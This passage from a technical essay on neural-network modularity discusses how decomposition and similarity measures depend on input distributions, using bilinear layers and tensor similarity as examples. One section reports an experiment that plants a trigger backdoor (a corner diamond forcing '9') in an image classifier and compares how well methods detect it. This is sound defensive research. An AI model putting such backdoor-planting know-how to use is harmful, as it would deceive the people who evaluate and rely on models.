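The discussion under the 2022 post began with a reader who assumed that the researchers would use recorded activations to estimate an underlying distribution, and worried that this would be very hard with so many neurons. Someone replied for McDougall's group that they didn't plan to estimate one. They would treat the frequencies recorded on the training data as the distribution itself, since those are the frequencies that training uses.

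This removes the problem of estimation, but it ties the result to one set of examples. If each of 60,000 images produces a different pattern in B, the entropy of B calculated from the counts is 15.9 bits, regardless of what B computes. With twice as many images, it could be 16.9 bits. Another reader replied that one can still speak of the distribution that the training examples came from, which wouldn't depend on sample size.

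One reason to define modularity relative to the training data is that an image classifier's signals on random noise may be accidents that training selected neither for nor against. But "the training distribution" can be ambiguous. Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text and then on a smaller set of conversations, and users later give it inputs that differ from both. The group was open to testing unusual inputs but didn't know how to choose them in a principled way. One reader was uncomfortable with running a very capable system on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

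Whether a definition should use a dataset depends partly on how the modules will be used. We can use ordinary photographs to explain how a classifier recognises them, but to remove a module from a system that strangers will use, we need to know what happens on inputs that the developers didn't collect.

### Inputs near a decision boundary

Lee and colleagues let the combined components disagree with the original network on at most a fraction ε of the inputs near a decision boundary. They focus on these inputs because small changes far from a boundary don't affect the prediction, so a test on all inputs can hide disagreements near one, where the classifier is most sensitive.

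They prove that the combined components then disagree with the original on at most a share $\varepsilon+\delta$ of all inputs, where δ is the probability of a disagreement far from any boundary. But this bound only adds two kinds of disagreement together, and the theorem doesn't show that δ is small. Components could therefore do well near the boundary and still fail on easier inputs far from it.

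The distance to a boundary is hard to compute in a large network, so Lee and colleagues instead use the margin between the two highest logits and test on the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins. They correct for sampling error, but the correction doesn't account for inputs that have small margins but are far from the boundary, which can happen where the logits change slowly.

Their procedure, SAVED, has four steps:

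1. Make one component for each class. It starts as a full copy of the network that compares the class's logit with the highest of the others.
2. Generate inputs near the boundary. The procedure changes a real input until the prediction flips, then repeatedly takes the midpoint between two inputs with different predictions.
3. Freeze the weights and learn a mask for each component that removes half of its neurons or channels, while trying to preserve its predictions on both the real and the generated inputs.
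4. Recombine the components by choosing the class with the highest score. The decomposition passes if disagreement is at most 10 per cent, no two components have an overlap above 0.5, and every component has lost at least 30 per cent of the units.

As before, overlap is the share of two components' combined units that both use. Lee and colleagues tested BERT-small, a transformer for text, on DBPedia-14, which has 14 classes, and on AG News, which has four. They also compared their masks with two existing pruning methods:

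| Task | Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | Learned masks, all units start equal | 0.052 | 0.363 | passes |
| AG News | Learned masks | 0.213 | 0.395 | fails |
| DBPedia-14 | Learned masks, start from weight sizes | 0.127 | 0.922 | fails |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | fails |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, whole units | 0.380 | 0.989 | fails |
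| DBPedia-14 | Mutual information, whole units | 0.349 | 0.867 | fails |

Wanda's result for single weights shows why the limit on overlap is necessary. Its 14 components hardly ever disagree with the original near the boundary, but they are nearly identical to each other.

Both vision models, ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10. Masks that removed whole units kept the components distinct but changed too many predictions near the boundary. Masks that removed single weights could preserve the predictions, but only when the components overlapped almost completely. In their abstract, Lee and colleagues write that language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries under decomposition", but this claim rests on success in one of two language tasks. They also conclude that the outcome depends on how a model represents its classes, not on the decomposition method.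 Their table weakens this conclusion, because on DBPedia-14 changing the starting point of the mask search turned a pass into a fail. The vision models may also have decompositions that the search missed.

Even the successful decomposition is far from a partition. Two components that each keep a random half of the units will on average share a quarter of all units and together use three-quarters, an overlap of about 0.33. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14 was 0.363, so those two components shared 53 per cent of their units. Since each of the 14 components keeps half of the units, an average unit belongs to seven of them. The result shows that half of the network is enough to score each class, which is much weaker than showing that the network has 14 parts.

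The components also aren't equally reliable. The component for the median class disagreed with the original on 7 per cent of inputs near the boundary, but the component for the worst class disagreed on 51 per cent. The combined prediction was still good because other components made up for the errors, but that doesn't help someone who wants to verify or reuse the worst component by itself.

This definition measures everything on one privileged distribution of inputs and gives all the weight to those near a boundary. This choice is less arbitrary because the boundary comes from the network, not the data. But the data still determine which parts of the boundary count, and how much.

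### Taking a layer apart without data

Some networks make it possible to study function directly from the weights. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying ReLU:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. Any output of the layer is therefore a sum of products of two inputs with fixed coefficients, which we can put in a symmetric matrix $Q$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, split this matrix into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

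$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2$$

For example, the product $x_1x_2$ becomes $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. In classifiers for handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits, and they were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

This helps with the problem in the first example. An interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ shows up as a non-zero coefficient, and it can't switch off over part of the input range as a ReLU neuron can. A network built from such layers computes polynomials, and two polynomials that agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 agree everywhere. So the network's tracks can't be perfectly separate for inputs between 0 and 1 but interact outside that range.

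But they can be almost separate. Suppose a deep network of this kind adds $0.001(x_1x_2)^5$ to $y_1$. This term is at most 0.001 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, but reaches about 1,049 when both are 4. We would still have to decide how large an interaction must be to matter, and on which inputs.

Pearce and colleagues also found that, without regularisation, their digit classifiers learned patterns in pixels at the edge of the image, which were active in fewer than 1 per cent of examples. They used the weights alone to build a pattern that changed only those pixels and made the network misclassify digits. The weights involved would barely affect a modularity score averaged over ordinary digits.

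Pearce and colleagues' method requires choosing which outputs of a layer to explain. In a shallow classifier these are the classes. In deeper models they take the outputs from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train on activations from a dataset, so the choice of what to explain still depends on data. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear layers, had already raised doubts about how far such features depend on the data and how they behave on unusual inputs.

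### Comparing functions without data

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare whole networks of this polynomial kind. They list "dataset independence" as a requirement for a good comparison. Their other requirements are that changes of weights that preserve the function shouldn't affect the score, and that it should be practical to calculate for large networks. If $\mathbf A$ and $\mathbf B$ contain the coefficients of two networks, their tensor similarity is

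$$\mathrm{sim}_M(\mathbf A,\mathbf B)=\frac{\langle\mathbf A\mid M\mid\mathbf B\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf A\rVert_M\,\lVert\mathbf B\rVert_M},$$

where $M$ determines how much each combination of coefficients counts. A method that works through the layers one at a time makes the calculation manageable. A score of 1 means that one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues need no dataset, but they do use an input distribution. They choose $M$ so that the top line of the formula equals the average product of the two networks' outputs when every input is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The guarantee about a score of 1 holds whatever the inputs are, but lower scores depend on this choice. Take two networks that compute $x$ and $x+0.1x^2$. If the input is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, their similarity is

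$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.03\,\sigma^2}},$$

which is 0.985 at σ = 1 and 0.5 at σ = 10. Whether these networks are nearly the same therefore depends on how large the inputs usually are.

The fixed distribution can still be useful. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then trained it further on data in which a small black diamond in the corner always meant "9". The network learned this backdoor and obeyed it 96 per cent of the time, while its accuracy on clean images barely revealed it. To measure how clearly each method detected the change, they took the average similarity between saved versions from the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity between versions from opposite sides:

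| Method | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |

Outputs on images with the diamond give the clearest signal, but using them requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity does best among the methods that don't require this, but it needs an earlier version of the network for comparison, and the last row also requires knowing which output to examine. The result may also depend on the polynomial architecture. Weights that detect a diamond in a polynomial network will usually respond a little to Gaussian noise, whereas a ReLU neuron with a large negative bias might output zero on nearly all of it.

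Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested how well the Gaussian score predicts behaviour on other inputs. They trained small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine distributions that included uniform, correlated and mostly zero inputs. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' actual outputs. For the ninth, the correlation was 0.61. The last number in that distribution was always −10, so it was almost never the second-highest and many of the weights didn't matter. This exception is relevant to modularity because, as with the network whose second term never fires, the Gaussian inputs use weights that the real inputs don't.

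The online summary of this work, also called *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, describes the comparison as covering "ALL inputs". A reader objected that in a language model, most of the measured difference would then come from random strings of text. The reply was that this is an advantage, and that anyone who disagrees could replace $M$ with a covariance matrix from a dataset they care about, which would make the choice of inputs explicit again. A covariance matrix also isn't always enough, because for a quadratic layer, the average product of two outputs depends on averages of products of four inputs. The covariance determines these only in special cases, such as Gaussian inputs with a known mean.

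Tensor similarity doesn't find modules. It depends only on the functions that networks compute, so a modular network and a non-modular one that compute the same function would have a similarity of 1. But it could be part of a modularity measure. We could delete the connections between two proposed modules and calculate how similar the resulting network is to the original. This would need no data, though it would still rely on the Gaussian assumption. It wouldn't work for ReLU networks or standard transformers, and the language model in these experiments had only two layers and 2.9 million parameters.

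### A stability test

One person in the 2022 discussion suggested comparing results on the training data with results on random noise. If they were very similar, nobody would have to decide which distribution was more natural, and if they were very different, that would be interesting too. We can turn this into a general test:

1. Choose the network, the units, the modularity measure and a rule for the number of modules.
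2. Before looking at any results, choose several input distributions. They might include the training data, subsets of it, the same data with different frequencies, data from another source, and noise.
3. Find the best partition on each distribution. Repeat the search with new samples and random seeds, to see how much the partition varies when the distribution stays the same.
4. Report how far the partitions agree, and the modularity score on each distribution.

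We could measure agreement between two partitions by adapting Lee and colleagues' overlap ratio: the number of pairs of units that both partitions put in the same module, divided by the number that at least one does. Suppose six units split into $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{4,5,6\}$ on the training data, and into $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4,5,6\}$ on noise. The first partition has six such pairs, the second has seven, and they share four, so the agreement is $4/9$, or 0.44. A random split into groups of two and four would score 0.29 on average, so moving a single unit has removed most of the agreement beyond chance.

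The modularity score matters as well, because the partition can stay the same while the modules stop being separate. In the network with two tracks, the natural modules are the track from $x_1$ to $y_1$ and the track from $x_2$ to $y_2$. With inputs up to 4, this is probably still the best division, but the modules now exchange information. The neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-3)$ never fires on inputs between 0 and 1, so an information measure can put it in either module. We should therefore compare only the units that are active on both distributions, and report how many we left out.

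Low agreement doesn't always mean that the modules depend on the inputs. If many partitions score almost equally well, the search may choose a different one each time. To check this, we can score the partition from one distribution on another. If it does nearly as well there as the best partition, the disagreement isn't important. Bayat Makou and colleagues used similar reasoning when they tested whether circuits found on different words could replace each other.

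*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that independently trained networks, each learning five rules at once, developed similar task-selective groups of weights. This suggests that training reliably produces such groups, but not that the groups in any one network would stay the same on different inputs.

A measure can also pass the stability test for bad reasons. The n-cut never uses the inputs, so repeating the same search always gives perfect agreement. A rule that puts every unit in one module also gives perfect agreement. The test is informative only if the measure responds to what the network does and its modules also pass an independent check such as ablation.

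The result will depend on the class of distributions too. A narrow class makes agreement easy, while a class that includes every conceivable input may require stability on inputs that never occur. Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* requires that a true name generalise as intended, but this doesn't determine which class to choose, because it leaves open what we intend. Someone who plans to edit a deployed language model could include conversations, code, rare languages and deliberate attacks. A partition that stayed the same across all of these would be useful to that person even if it changed on random strings.
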